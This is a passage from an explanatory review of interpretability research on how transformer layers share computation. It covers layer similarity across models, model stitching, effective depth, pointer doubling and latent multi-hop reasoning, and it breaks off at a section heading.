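The position of the best match is also less informative than it looks, because the two ends of the diagonal are close to guaranteed. Both models start from the same tokens and end by predicting the same next token, so their first and last layers should match. An 8-layer model could do what a 4-layer model's first two layers do, use four layers for new reasoning steps, and then do what the 4-layer model's last two layers do. Its layers 1 and 2 would match the small model's layers 1 and 2, and its layers 7 and 8 would match layers 3 and 4, so the best matches would still climb from one corner of the grid to the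 other. Only high errors in layers 3 to 6 would reveal the new steps, so it matters which ranges of layers were hard to predict in the Qwen pair, and how large the errors were.

### Nearest neighbours across 24 models

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared far more models and trained no maps. They ran the same 2,048 web texts through 24 open models from five developers, with between 16 and 80 layers. After every layer, they recorded the stream at the last token of each text and listed, for each text, the ten others whose streams pointed in the most similar direction. Two layers count as similar if their lists largely overlap, and random lists would overlap by about 0.5%.

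For a text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 9B shared seven of their ten nearest neighbours. Llama's layer 30 had none of the same neighbours as its layer 10, but shared six of its ten with Gemma's layer 40. So the lists of neighbours change from layer to layer within a model, but models from different companies have similar lists in a similar order.

In every pair of models, layers near the diagonal were more alike than layers away from it, and the difference was statistically significant. This partly answers the worry about a single pair. But the test used a very wide diagonal. For layer 10 of Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers, the diagonal region covers layers 10 to 58 of Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80. That range includes both layer 10, the match composition predicts, and layer 25, the match spreading predicts, so the test can't distinguish between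 the two accounts. Wolfram and Schein also found that the most similar layer was at a roughly proportional depth in every pair, which is better evidence.

The match between these two models is uneven. The early layers correspond almost one to one, the middle layers of the 70-billion-parameter model are compressed into a few layers of the smaller one, and the late layers all resemble each other. Wolfram and Schein say that the first 15 to 20 layers generally match one to one across models. That is hard to reconcile with proportional depth, since layer 15 is 0.47 of the way through Mistral 7B but only 0.19 of the way through Llama 3.1 70B. They suggest that models of every size have to parse their input, while the middle layers may do more abstract, optional work that small models can compress. If so, a deeper model has about the same number of early layers as a shallower one, and only its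 middle is stretched.

Wolfram and Schein also found that middle layers are as similar across models as early and late ones. This counts against the imagined model with four new layers in its middle, because new steps there should leave the large model's middle layers without good counterparts in the smaller one.

This is only moderately strong evidence, because a list of neighbours can depend on superficial features of the texts. Many of the texts that appeared in both models' lists at the earlier layers ended with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter. An intermediate result that a model uses for a few maths problems would also barely affect which web pages are neighbours.

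The diagonal at least depends on real language. When Wolfram and Schein used strings of 100 random characters, different models still found many of the same neighbours for each string, but the diagonal disappeared. Both early and late layers grouped the strings by their last few characters.

Comparing neighbours also has an advantage over comparing the overall arrangement of the vectors. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) re-examined the proposal that good models converge on the same representation of the world. The usual similarity scores vary with model width even when the models are unrelated, and picking the best match from more layers inflates them. After correction for both effects, most of the apparent agreement in overall arrangement disappeared, but the agreement about near neighbours remained significant.

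### Running the top of one model on the bottom of another

Similar streams don't guarantee that one model's layers can use what another model's layers computed. Model stitching tests whether they can by running a text through the lower layers of one model, translating the resulting stream with a simple map, and feeding it to the upper layers of a second model to complete the prediction.

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this with three pairs of models, each pair from one family. They trained a map in each direction, with a penalty that pushed the two maps to undo each other. They fixed a layer in the smaller model and took the layer of the larger model whose activations correlated with it best, so the position of the matching layer is a result. The table gives the next-token prediction loss, where lower is better.

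| Pair | Matched layers (relative depth) | Smaller model alone | Larger model alone | Smaller model's lower layers, larger model's upper layers | Larger model, with its stream mapped to the smaller model's space and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3 of 6 and 4 of 12 (0.50 and 0.33) | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 6 of 12 and 10 of 24 (0.50 and 0.42) | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 2.81 |
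| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 20 of 26 and 33 of 42 (0.77 and 0.79) | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.66 |

In the Gemma pair, the best-matching layer is at almost the same relative depth. In the Pythia pair, it is closer to the same layer number, and the GPT-2 pair is in between. Three pairs are too few to establish a rule, but this is what we would expect if early layers tend to match by number and later ones by relative depth.

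The stitched GPT-2 model predicts only about as well as GPT-2 small does alone, even though it runs the upper 14 layers of a stronger model. The two models share enough that those layers can use what the smaller one computed, but they can't make up for what it left out. In the other two pairs, the stitched model does worse than the smaller model alone. Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker model consistently limits the result.

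When Chen and colleagues mapped GPT-2 medium's stream into GPT-2 small's space and back, the loss rose by only 1.4%, so the smaller model's narrower stream isn't the main obstacle, at least for GPT-2. That stream has room for nearly everything the larger model needs, but by its sixth layer GPT-2 small either has not computed all of it or has not stored it in a form that a linear map can use. A diagonal in the Qwen experiment is compatible with such a gap.

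But the gap need not consist of longer chains of reasoning. Chen and colleagues broke GPT-2 small's stream into features using a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each vector as a combination of a few directions from a long list. To sort the features, they had another language model rewrite sentences with the same structure and different content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become a sentence about fostering cats, dogs and fish. They counted features that were active on every version as structural and the rest as semantic. Most structural features carried over to GPT-2 medium fairly well, while semantic features tended to carry over either very well or badly.

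Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use their additional dimensions mostly for increasingly specific meanings, while the core of language modelling stays similar. If so, the larger models would represent new content without computing more deeply. They acknowledge that the method for sorting features is noisy. GPT-2 medium is also both wider and deeper than GPT-2 small, so the comparison can't show whether the new features come from the added width or the added depth.

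A successful stitch is imperfect evidence that two models compute the same thing. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) discusses a case where networks that used different visual cues for the same task could still be stitched together, and agrees that a high similarity score is misleading there. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues that functional similarity requires good maps in both directions, because a map can't create information that its input lacks. Csordás and colleagues trained maps only from the small model to the large one. This is the right direction for finding new computation in the large model, but it can't show whether the large model keeps everything the small one has.

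### Effective depth from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters

If deeper models are stretched versions of shallower ones, the point at which layers switch from building to refining should stay at the same relative depth as models grow. Hu and colleagues tested this on Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes. They used the three cut-offs described earlier, one based on cosine similarity and two on the logit lens. For the first, they average the cosine similarities of the attention blocks, the feed-forward blocks and the whole layers. Dividing the position of a cut-off by the number of layers gives a share. These are the shares for the instruction-tuned models on the maths problems of GSM8K:

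| Parameters | Layers | Contributions begin to point along the stream | Distance between logit lens and final prediction falls to half its maximum | Overlap of the five likeliest tokens passes 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The cosine share hardly changes, while the number of layers behind it more than doubles, from 21 of 28 to 47 of 64. Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models repeat the same pattern of use over more layers. (They also found little change with harder tasks or with training for long chains of thought.)

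The largest model has 36 more layers than the smallest, 26 before the switch and 10 after it. This keeps the share nearly constant, as stretching predicts. If all 36 had only refined the prediction, the switch would have stayed at layer 21 and the share would have fallen to 0.33. If all 36 had done new work before the switch, only seven refining layers would have remained and the share would have risen to 0.89. The stable share rules out the idea that the extra layers are all idle, but it doesn't show whether the 26 layers before the switch repeat the smaller model's computation in finer steps or carry out longer chains of computation.

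The measures also give different estimates of how much of a model is in use. Across all the models and tasks, the effective share is mostly about 0.6 to 0.7 by the cosine measure and about 0.8 to 0.95 by the two logit lens measures. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the cosine measure counts 17 layers as spare, and the logit lens measures count three to five. Either the layers that only the cosine measure counts as spare still change the prediction a lot, or the logit lens can't read the prediction until it is in the output layer's format.

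The logit lens shares also vary for reasons other than depth. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models both have 28 layers and the same cosine share, but both logit lens cut-offs come about three layers later in the larger model. Hu and colleagues mention that these shares tend to rise slightly with model size, and depth cannot explain all of that trend.

A few results are plainly outliers. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model further to write long chains of thought. The logit lens distance gives this model an effective share of 0.07 on GSM8K maths problems, or two layers of 28. The same measure gives 0.75 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday sentence completion, and the overlap measure gives 0.86 on GSM8K. A model can't plausibly finish its useful work in two layers on one task and in 21 on an easier one, so an early dip in the curve probably crossed the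 threshold. The cosine measure also has an outlier, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in maths that scores 0.43 on GSM8K and 0.61 on the other two tasks. Differences of a few hundredths between models therefore mean very little.

### How far each layer turns the stream

Liu and colleagues avoid cut-offs altogether and measure how much each layer changes the direction of the stream. They take the angle between the stream before a layer and the stream after it:

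```
θ(l)  =  arccos( cosine similarity of h(l−1) and h(l) )
```

If the stream is (10, 0) and a layer adds (0, 5), the layer turns the stream by about 27 degrees. The measurements come from running 4,800 web documents, about two million tokens, through several Pythia models. In the 24-layer model with 410 million parameters, the first and last layers turn the stream by close to 90 degrees. Most layers in between turn it by similar, much smaller angles, typically around 26 degrees.

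Across Pythia models of different depths, the first and last layers turn the residual stream by a large angle. The average turn of a middle layer shrinks roughly as one over the depth, so doubling the number of layers about halves it. Both forms of spreading predict this shrinkage, but composition doesn't.

The smaller turns in deeper models seem to reflect smaller steps. The growth of the stream could produce some of this shrinkage, but if every layer added a vector of the same length at right angles to the stream, the average turn would fall only with the square root of the depth, so doubling the depth would cut it by about 30%, not by half. Liu and colleagues also found that the middle layers barely change the stream's length. However, the Pythia models differ in width as well as depth, and the measurement doesn't separate their effects.

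Liu and colleagues also looked for tokens whose stream stops changing early, as expected for easy inputs under composition. They found this in only 0.4% of tokens in the 410-million-parameter model, and the ones they checked were the first tokens of documents, which have no earlier text to process. The streams of the other tokens changed by similar amounts throughout the middle layers. Models from the Qwen 2.5 family and from OPT, an older open family from Meta, gave similar results. The OPT models differed most, because their last layer makes no wide turn on average.

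To tell smooth refinement from averaging, Liu and colleagues measured the angle between the contributions of neighbouring layers. In smooth refinement, neighbouring contributions should point in similar directions. The measured angles were large, which favours averaging. Since it was unclear how large the angles should be in either case, they also trained small networks of 6 to 48 layers to imitate a 128-layer network. The layers of that network had unrelated random weights, so there was no smooth path to follow. Like the language models, the trained networks had even turns across the layers, turns that shrank as one over the depth, and neighbouring contributions close to right angles. The way loss falls with depth also favours averaging. Liu and colleagues accept that some other mechanism could produce the same pattern.

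Angles describe what layers do on average, not what any one layer does. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the layers clearly divide the work. They gave the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle", and corrupted the vectors for "The Space Needle" so that the model failed. They then restored the correct stream at one layer and one token at a time, and recorded how likely "Seattle" became. Two separate groups of layers stood out, an earlier one that gathered information about the Space Needle from the tokens of its name and a later one that extracted the city at the word "downtown".

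Within each group, the effect varied from layer to layer. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the knowledge is distributed over several layers that do similar, noisy work. This fits the weaker kind of composition described earlier, in which extra layers mostly enlarge the groups.

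## How a chain of reasoning steps is worked out across layers

The layers complete the Space Needle prompt in two stages, even though it takes only one fact. A question with several hops seems to need more stages, but it can take far fewer than one layer per hop because a transformer can work on many hops at once. If a 32-layer model instead followed the hops one at a time, using at least one layer for each, it could follow at most 32 in one pass.

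### Pointer doubling

Suppose a text lists eight links in scrambled order, with A leading to B, B to C, and so on up to H, which leads to I. The task is to find where eight steps from A lead. Following one link at a time takes eight rounds. Pointer doubling, a standard trick in parallel computing, takes three. In each round, every item switches from pointing at its current target to pointing at that target's target.

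```
start     A→B   B→C   C→D   D→E   E→F   F→G   G→H   H→I
round 1   A→C   B→D   C→E   D→F   E→G   F→H   G→I
round 2   A→E   B→F   C→G   D→H   E→I
round 3   A→I
```

Each pointer covers two links after one round, four after two and eight after three, so ten rounds would cover 1,024 links. An attention block can carry out one round. If the token for A holds a pointer to C, attention finds the token for C and copies its pointer to A's token. Attention updates every other token the same way in parallel.

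This method takes fewer sequential steps because it does extra work in parallel. Its three rounds make 13 new pointers, only seven of which contribute to the answer. Each round still depends on the one before, so this is composition, but with three dependent steps instead of the obvious method's eight. Most of the intermediate items never appear at A's token, because its pointer goes from B to C to E to I, skipping D, F, G and H.

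### How many layers are enough

In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) studied a version of this with strings of letters. In the string baebcabebdea, one hop from the final a means finding the previous a and reading the letter after it, which is b. A second hop starts at that b, finds the b before it and reads the next letter, c. They proved that a transformer with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers (the brackets mean rounding down) can do k such hops. Three layers are enough for two hops, five for eight and six for sixteen. The construction needs one attention head per layer, and the length of its vectors doesn't grow with the number of hops.

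The proof allows any computation within a single token. A real feed-forward block can do much less, so a real model may need more layers than the formula gives.

The matching lower bound, that the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to log k, is conditional on a widely used conjecture about networks of machines with limited memory. The conjecture is that such machines need a number of message rounds that grows with log N to tell one ring of N points from two rings of N/2 points. The bound also assumes that the model is narrow, with its vector length times its number of heads staying below roughly k. Without some such limit, one token could gather the whole text into its vector and compute the answer at once.

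Sanford and colleagues also trained small transformers of two to six layers on up to 16 hops. The four-layer model did well up to 4 hops, the five-layer model up to 8 and the six-layer model up to 16. The attention patterns in the trained models closely matched the intermediate pointers in the construction. So ordinary training can find the doubling method, at least on this task.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved similar results for two other problems, using a model of the transformer whose computation within each token is closer to practice. The first problem is whether a path connects two points in a network. In each round, their transformer records which pairs of points are joined by a path of up to a certain length, by checking for a midpoint that both can reach. That length doubles each round. For n points this takes 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers (⌈ ⌉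 means rounding up), so 32 layers are enough for 128 points and 80 for about two billion.

However, the input must list every pair of points and show whether they are linked, followed by n³ blank tokens (for n points) that the model uses as workspace. Some attention heads must also be able to look ahead in the text. For 128 points, the workspace alone is about 2.1 million tokens, so context length would limit a real 32-layer model long before depth did.

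The second problem is recognising regular languages, which are patterns that a machine with a fixed number of states can check by reading from left to right. Keeping track of five cups while someone shuffles them is an example. Shuffles 1 and 2 combine into a single shuffle, as do 3 and 4, so eight shuffles reduce to four, then two, then one. This takes 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for n shuffles, which means that 32 layers can handle 64 and 80 layers can handle 262,144. (The figures in the paper's introduction, 107 and 440,000, leave out the rounding.)

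Merrill and Sabharwal then trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers to track the shuffles and recorded the longest sequence on which the best run at each depth was still at least 95% accurate. A good fit to the results was

```
layers  =  4.8 × log₂(length) − 15.8
```

Doubling the number of shuffles required about five more layers. Extra width helped much less. At a fixed depth of six layers, doubling the width let the model track only about seven more shuffles.

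If standard conjectures in complexity theory are right, no fixed number of layers can solve these problems at every length. For some other problems, such as working out the output of an arbitrary logic circuit, most theorists don't expect any logarithmic shortcut to exist. The number of layers a chain needs therefore depends on the kind of chain as well as its length.

For chains that allow doubling, a model can compose without using an extra layer for each hop. Going from four hops to eight might take one more layer or five, and either increase would be easy to miss in an 80-layer model. This is a problem for tests, such as Csordás and colleagues' depth score, that rely on a composing model using many more layers on harder problems.

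### Chains that are hard to shorten

Doubling works because every link has its own place in the text, and the model can start combining links before it is clear which ones matter. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a model that could not do this, because a mask on its attention let each point of a graph read only its direct neighbours. The model ran the same layers at every step, and a question with N hops needed at least N steps. After training on one to five hops, it answered questions of up to eight hops perfectly if it had enough steps, but did no better than chance at ten. A wider model also solved ten-hop questions, so the limit came from the width.

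An ordinary transformer has no such mask, but facts learned in training create a similar problem. In "Who was the mother of the author of *Frankenstein*?", the link from Mary Shelley to her mother is not in the text, and no token represents Mary Shelley until some layer has identified the author. Unless the model looks up the mothers of several likely authors in parallel, or has memorised the answer to the whole question, it must identify Shelley before it can look up her mother.

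Experiments on stored facts fit this. *Language Models Can Learn Implicit Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of layers a model needed grew in proportion to the number of hops. The amount of training data it needed grew exponentially, although *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, reports that a training curriculum could reduce this amount considerably.

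So the slow logarithmic growth mostly applies to chains whose links are all in the prompt, while chains of remembered facts need closer to one lookup per hop. Even then, a model with 32 layers seems to have more than enough for two or three lookups, so if it fails on such questions, the cause must be something other than simply having too few layers.

### The bridge entity and the late second hop

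To see whether a model works out the unstated Mary Shelley on the way to the answer, researchers look for a representation of her in the residual stream. The logit lens can do this, but it is unreliable in early layers. Patchscopes instead has the model describe the vector in words. It takes the residual stream vector at one token and layer and inserts it at a placeholder at the end of a second prompt, which lists a few names, each with a short description. If the model then describes an English novelist called Mary Shelley, the vector must have carried enough information to identify her. This shows that the bridge entity was available at that point, but not that any later layer used it.

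In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) combined Patchscopes with an intervention. As Pan and colleagues describe the results, early layers identify the bridge entity (the answer to the first hop), the model passes it forward, and later layers use it to complete the second hop. Many wrong answers came from questions where the first hop finished late.

If the first hop finishes too late, the second can fail, because each layer has its own weights. Suppose only layers 12 to 18 of a 32-layer model can retrieve the name of Mary Shelley's mother. If Mary Shelley's name is in the residual stream by layer 9, the second lookup works. If it only appears at layer 20, the lookup fails because the remaining 12 layers don't contain the fact.

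Biran and colleagues tested this by back-patching, copying the stream from a later layer into an earlier one and rerunning the layers above the earlier one. The layers that hold the second fact then run again with the bridge entity in their input. For up to 66% of the questions that a model had got wrong, some choice of layers produced the right answer. This figure is generous because a question counts as fixed if any pair of layers works, and finding that pair requires knowing the answer. Still, the result shows that the model often had both facts and the ability to use them, but in layers that came in an unhelpful order.

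This explanation predicts that a newly learned fact might work in one position in the chain and fail in another. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, so the models could not have memorised answers to the combined questions. Without chain of thought, the models failed to combine two invented facts, but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real. Suppose a model learns that an invented person, Kevin, lives in Lisbon. It may be able to name the river that flows through Kevin's city, because it has already met the fact about Lisbon's river in many contexts. One possible reason is that heavy exposure spreads a fact over more layers, while brief training puts it in only a few. The experiment didn't include measurements of the models' internals, so it can't confirm this.

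Small transformers trained from scratch on symbolic facts also had the most trouble with the second hop. In the studies that Pan and colleagues review, these models first memorised their training examples and learned to combine facts only much later. The second hop still limited their performance when they were tested on kinds of combination they had not seen in training.

### From Dallas to Austin

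Patchscopes can show that an intermediate result is present. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) also traces the effects of such a result. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The method replaces the model's feed-forward blocks with a network whose units, called features, usually have a recognisable meaning. It then draws an attribution graph, in which each node is a feature active on the prompt or a group of such features, and each arrow measures how much one node directly contributed to another.

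In the graph for this prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. Together, the Texas and capital features activate features that promote "Austin". A direct arrow also runs from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine the two-hop route through Texas with a remembered association.

When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is direct evidence that the model composes the two steps within a single pass, because changing the state halfway through would not have produced the new state's capital if the model had only remembered that Dallas goes with Austin.

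This evidence is limited because the substitute network reproduces the original model imperfectly, and Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The chain through Texas to Austin is also short, and the graph doesn't show how much longer a chain the same model could follow, or whether a model with more layers would follow a longer one.

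### Answers that appear before the steps leading to them

If each hop finishes before the next one starts, the entities in a chain should become readable in order, with the bridge entities at earlier layers than the answer. Xukai Liu, Ye Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested this on questions with up to four hops, while most earlier work had stopped at two. They used GPT-J-6B, an older open model, and Llama 3 8B, with questions from MQuAKE, a benchmark that lists the intermediate facts for each question.

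They kept a question only if the model had answered it and all the single-hop questions behind it correctly. They then applied Patchscopes at the last token of the subject (*Frankenstein* in the earlier example) and at the last token of the whole question. For each entity in the chain, they recorded how often Patchscopes could read it and the earliest layer where it could. The table gives the average earliest layer before any filtering of noisy outputs.

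| Model | Hops | First bridge entity, at the subject | Final answer, at the end of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 2 | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J-6B | 3 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J-6B | 4 | 5.4 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

On two-hop questions, the steps become readable in the expected order in both models. On four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the answer is readable before the first bridge entity, a pattern Xukai Liu and colleagues call layer-order inversion. At the last token alone, the three bridge entities in these questions become readable on average at layers 19.4, 13.2 and 6.1, and the answer at layer 4.2, the reverse of their order in the chain.

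The comparison across tokens is less clear-cut in GPT-J. On its 42 four-hop questions, compared with 275 for Llama, the answer appears at layer 9.5 on average, later than all three bridge entities at the subject token. But when questions are counted individually, the inversion does become more common with more hops, so a few extreme cases can't explain it.

An answer that is readable at layer 4 may be a guess based on the question's wording rather than the result of a calculation. If a question ends by asking for an official language, "English" is a good guess whatever came before it, so Patchscopes could produce "English" from a vector at the end of the question for that reason alone. Guessing would also explain the reverse order at the last token, because the entities closest to the end of the chain are most closely tied to the question's last words.

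Xukai Liu and colleagues propose a similar account, in which the early layers recall many related facts in parallel, with varying probabilities, and attention in the deeper layers extracts the ones relevant to the answer. Early recall of the answer at the last token acts somewhat like an intuition and can influence the final choice. The step-by-step patterns in earlier two-hop studies would then be the most probable route through this process rather than a fixed circuit.

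They also tested whether the early recall affects the output. They ran each question normally and again with random noise added to the subject's starting vector, then copied single activations from the noisy run into the normal one and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, disturbing the early layers at the last few tokens lowered this probability more than disturbing them at the subject, and the difference grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, the stronger model, disturbing the last tokens lowered it much less than disturbing the subject. So in the model with the clearest inversion, the early appearance of the answer seems to matter less than the information that starts from the subject.

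The paper weakens the simple idea that each hop has its own group of layers and the groups follow one another up the stack. It leaves open whether the models compose the hops. An answer can be readable early as a guess and still depend on a later calculation to confirm it, and the models' successes may be a mixture of guessing and calculation. The experiments used questions of two to four hops and models of about 30 layers, so the results can't show what a deeper model would do with longer chains. Xukai Liu and colleagues note that they could not test models of around 70 billion parameters.

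### How many hops models manage without writing anything down

The same data give a rough measure of how quickly performance falls as hops are added. When Llama 3 8B answered each hop of a question correctly on its own, it also answered the combined question correctly in 59% of two-hop cases and 41% of both three-hop and four-hop cases. GPT-J did so in 44%, 27% and 19% of cases. Some of these correct answers will come from shortcuts, where the model has learned a direct association between the start and the end of the chain.

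In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025) removed questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training. A typical question asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The year is the bridge entity, which links the two facts. The best models combined the facts in 80% of cases when the bridge was a country and only 5% when it was a year. Both kinds of question have two hops, so chain length can't explain the difference, which depends on how well the model can use each kind of intermediate result.

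Combining facts should be easier when the prompt states all of them. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models from scratch, with 24 to 32 layers and up to 8 billion parameters, on one to two trillion tokens of web text. He then tested them on a simple two-hop task. Three sentences give the birth years of three people, three more each say that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three, and the model has to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years scores 33.3%, and no model reliably beat that. The 8-billion-parameter transformers came closest, with about 50%, but most of their lead disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text were added.

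The construction by Sanford and colleagues does two hops in three layers, and these models had at least 24. Allen-Zhu attributes the failure to ordinary web text, which gives a model little reason to learn the skill, and recommends adding reasoning examples from early in training. These models had no training beyond pretraining, so the result doesn't carry over to finished assistants. It does show that a model can have many times the layers a task needs and still not learn to use them for that task.

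Commercial models are now much better at this. In 2026, one tester informally estimated that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could answer questions of roughly four to five hops without chain of thought, even when one or more hops needed a fairly rare fact. The estimate for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was two to three hops. Neither figure comes from a shared benchmark.

It is hard to tell whether more depth is behind the improvement, because OpenAI doesn't publish the architecture. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose that developers report one number for it. Building on the work of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, they measure the longest path through a model's computation that doesn't pass through readable text. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of length d and a text of S tokens, it is roughly

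```
depth  ≈  L × ( 4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17 )
```

For 32 layers, vectors of length 4,096 and a text of 8,192 tokens, this gives 78 operations per layer and 2,496 in total. With 80 layers and vectors twice as long, it gives 82 per layer and 6,560 in total. These are elementary operations, mostly additions inside large matrix multiplications, so the total is not the number of reasoning hops.

Across open models, this depth closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. Kimi K3 is one exception, since its design has more depth per layer. No open chain-of-thought model exceeds a depth of 17,000. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that the models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two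 or three times as deep as those models.

A chain of five hops uses few layers compared with the dozens in any large model. The work on late second hops suggests another way depth could help. In a looped model, which runs the same layers more than once, a bridge entity that appears too late on the first run is available when the layers holding the next fact run again. According to Sheffield and colleagues, some reports suggest that Astra works this way. If so, its ability to follow longer chains may come more from repeating each lookup than from its total number of layers.

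## Whether harder problems use more layers

If a model composes the steps of a problem across its layers, it should use more layers in sequence for a problem with five dependent steps than for one with two, and it should compute the fifth step in a later layer than the fourth. Neither pattern is expected if the model spreads the same computation over more layers. Csordás and colleagues looked for both patterns and found neither.

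Where pointer doubling works, the difference may be too small to see, so chains of remembered facts should give the clearer test.

### Erasing one token at one layer

Residual erasure measures how long a model goes on needing the information at a token. Csordás and colleagues run a prompt normally. Then they run it again and, after one layer, overwrite one token's stream with the average stream for that layer, which they compute over GSM8K problems. The other tokens keep their streams, and the remaining layers run as usual. The average vector looks roughly like a normal stream but carries no information about this particular token. With y for the output probabilities and a tilde for the altered run:

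```
erase token t after layer l:    h̃(l) at t  =  average of h(l)

effect(t, l)  =  largest ‖ y − ỹ ‖ over the answer tokens
```

Repeating this for every token and layer shows when each token stops mattering. Suppose a 32-layer model works through ((3+4)×2)−5 step by step, adding by layer 10, doubling by layer 15 and subtracting by layer 20. Erasing the 3 after layer 10 should then not change the answer, because the 7 is already stored at another token, while the 5 should matter until about layer 20. If the model handles the whole expression at once, all the numbers should stop mattering at about the same layer.

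Integrated gradients address the same question without overwriting anything. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when a value moves slightly, and it can mislead on its own. Suppose the score of the right answer rises one-for-one with a value until the value reaches 1, then stays flat, and the actual value is 2. The gradient there is zero, although setting the value to 0 would lower the score by 1. The method therefore averages the gradient along the straight line from a neutral baseline to the actual value and multiplies by the distance between them. With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1, the full amount the value added to the score. Csordás and colleagues computed this attribution for each token at each layer, using only the gradients of the answer tokens.

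On a basic arithmetic question, both measures showed that all tokens mattered about equally until the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, and that numbers needed late in the calculation did not stay important through more layers than numbers needed early. The results for a two-hop question were less clear, but they also showed no sign of useful computation in the second half of the layers. The 70-billion-parameter Llama behaved the same way. The Qwen 3 models used more of their layers, but again about the same number for every step. Csordás and colleagues take the arithmetic result to mean that no composition is happening.

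That is a strong conclusion to draw from single prompts. Erasure also only detects when the other tokens have finished copying information from a token, which can be well before they use it. For example, attention could copy the 5 to the last token at layer 8, where it would stay unused until the 14 is ready at layer 20. Erasing the 5 after layer 8 would then have no effect, even though the subtraction still comes last. At least for these prompts, the test does show that the Llama models have collected what they need from the question by about the middle layer. Any later computation happens at the answer tokens.

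### The depth score

To cover more problems, Csordás and colleagues condensed their layer-skipping test into one number. For each layer l they take the effect of skipping it on every later layer at later tokens, using the same relative change as before, and average over the later layers. The result is the layer's importance, e(l). The depth score is the average layer number, weighted by importance:

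```
d  =  [ 1·e(1) + 2·e(2) + … + L·e(L) ]  /  [ e(1) + e(2) + … + e(L) ]
```

These invented numbers for a 4-layer model show how it behaves.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Depth score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.90 |
| Harder problem, late layers matter more | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.36 |
| Harder problem, every layer matters twice as much | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.90 |

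They computed the score on 20 random examples per level from MATH, a set of competition problems sorted by difficulty, and from MQuAKE, where the number of hops is known. They also computed a version that defines importance by the change in output probabilities at later tokens. Neither score increased with difficulty or number of hops in Llama 3.1 8B or 70B or in any of the three Qwen 3 models.

How much this result rules out depends on how much a harder problem would change the depth score. In an 80-layer model where each of the first 40 layers has an importance of 0.5 and each of the others 0.1, the depth score is 27.2. If a harder problem raises layer 53 alone to 0.5, the score becomes 27.6, and if it raises layers 51 to 55, the score becomes 29.2. So the test would detect a large shift into the second half of the model, but one or two extra steps would be hard to detect with 20 examples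 per level.

The score is computed from the largest effect across tokens, so it also can't show whether a layer matters at more tokens in a harder problem.

A further experiment shows why it helps to check such a summary against individual examples. Csordás and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B for 10,000 steps on arithmetic problems from the DeepMind Math dataset, and the layer-skipping test then suggested that later layers mattered much more than before. On individual problems, though, only the last one or two tokens before the answer had changed, and erasure found no real difference in when the other tokens stopped mattering. Training on the answers alone made no difference either. (Models that they trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more layers for later steps.)

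### From everyday sentences to contest maths

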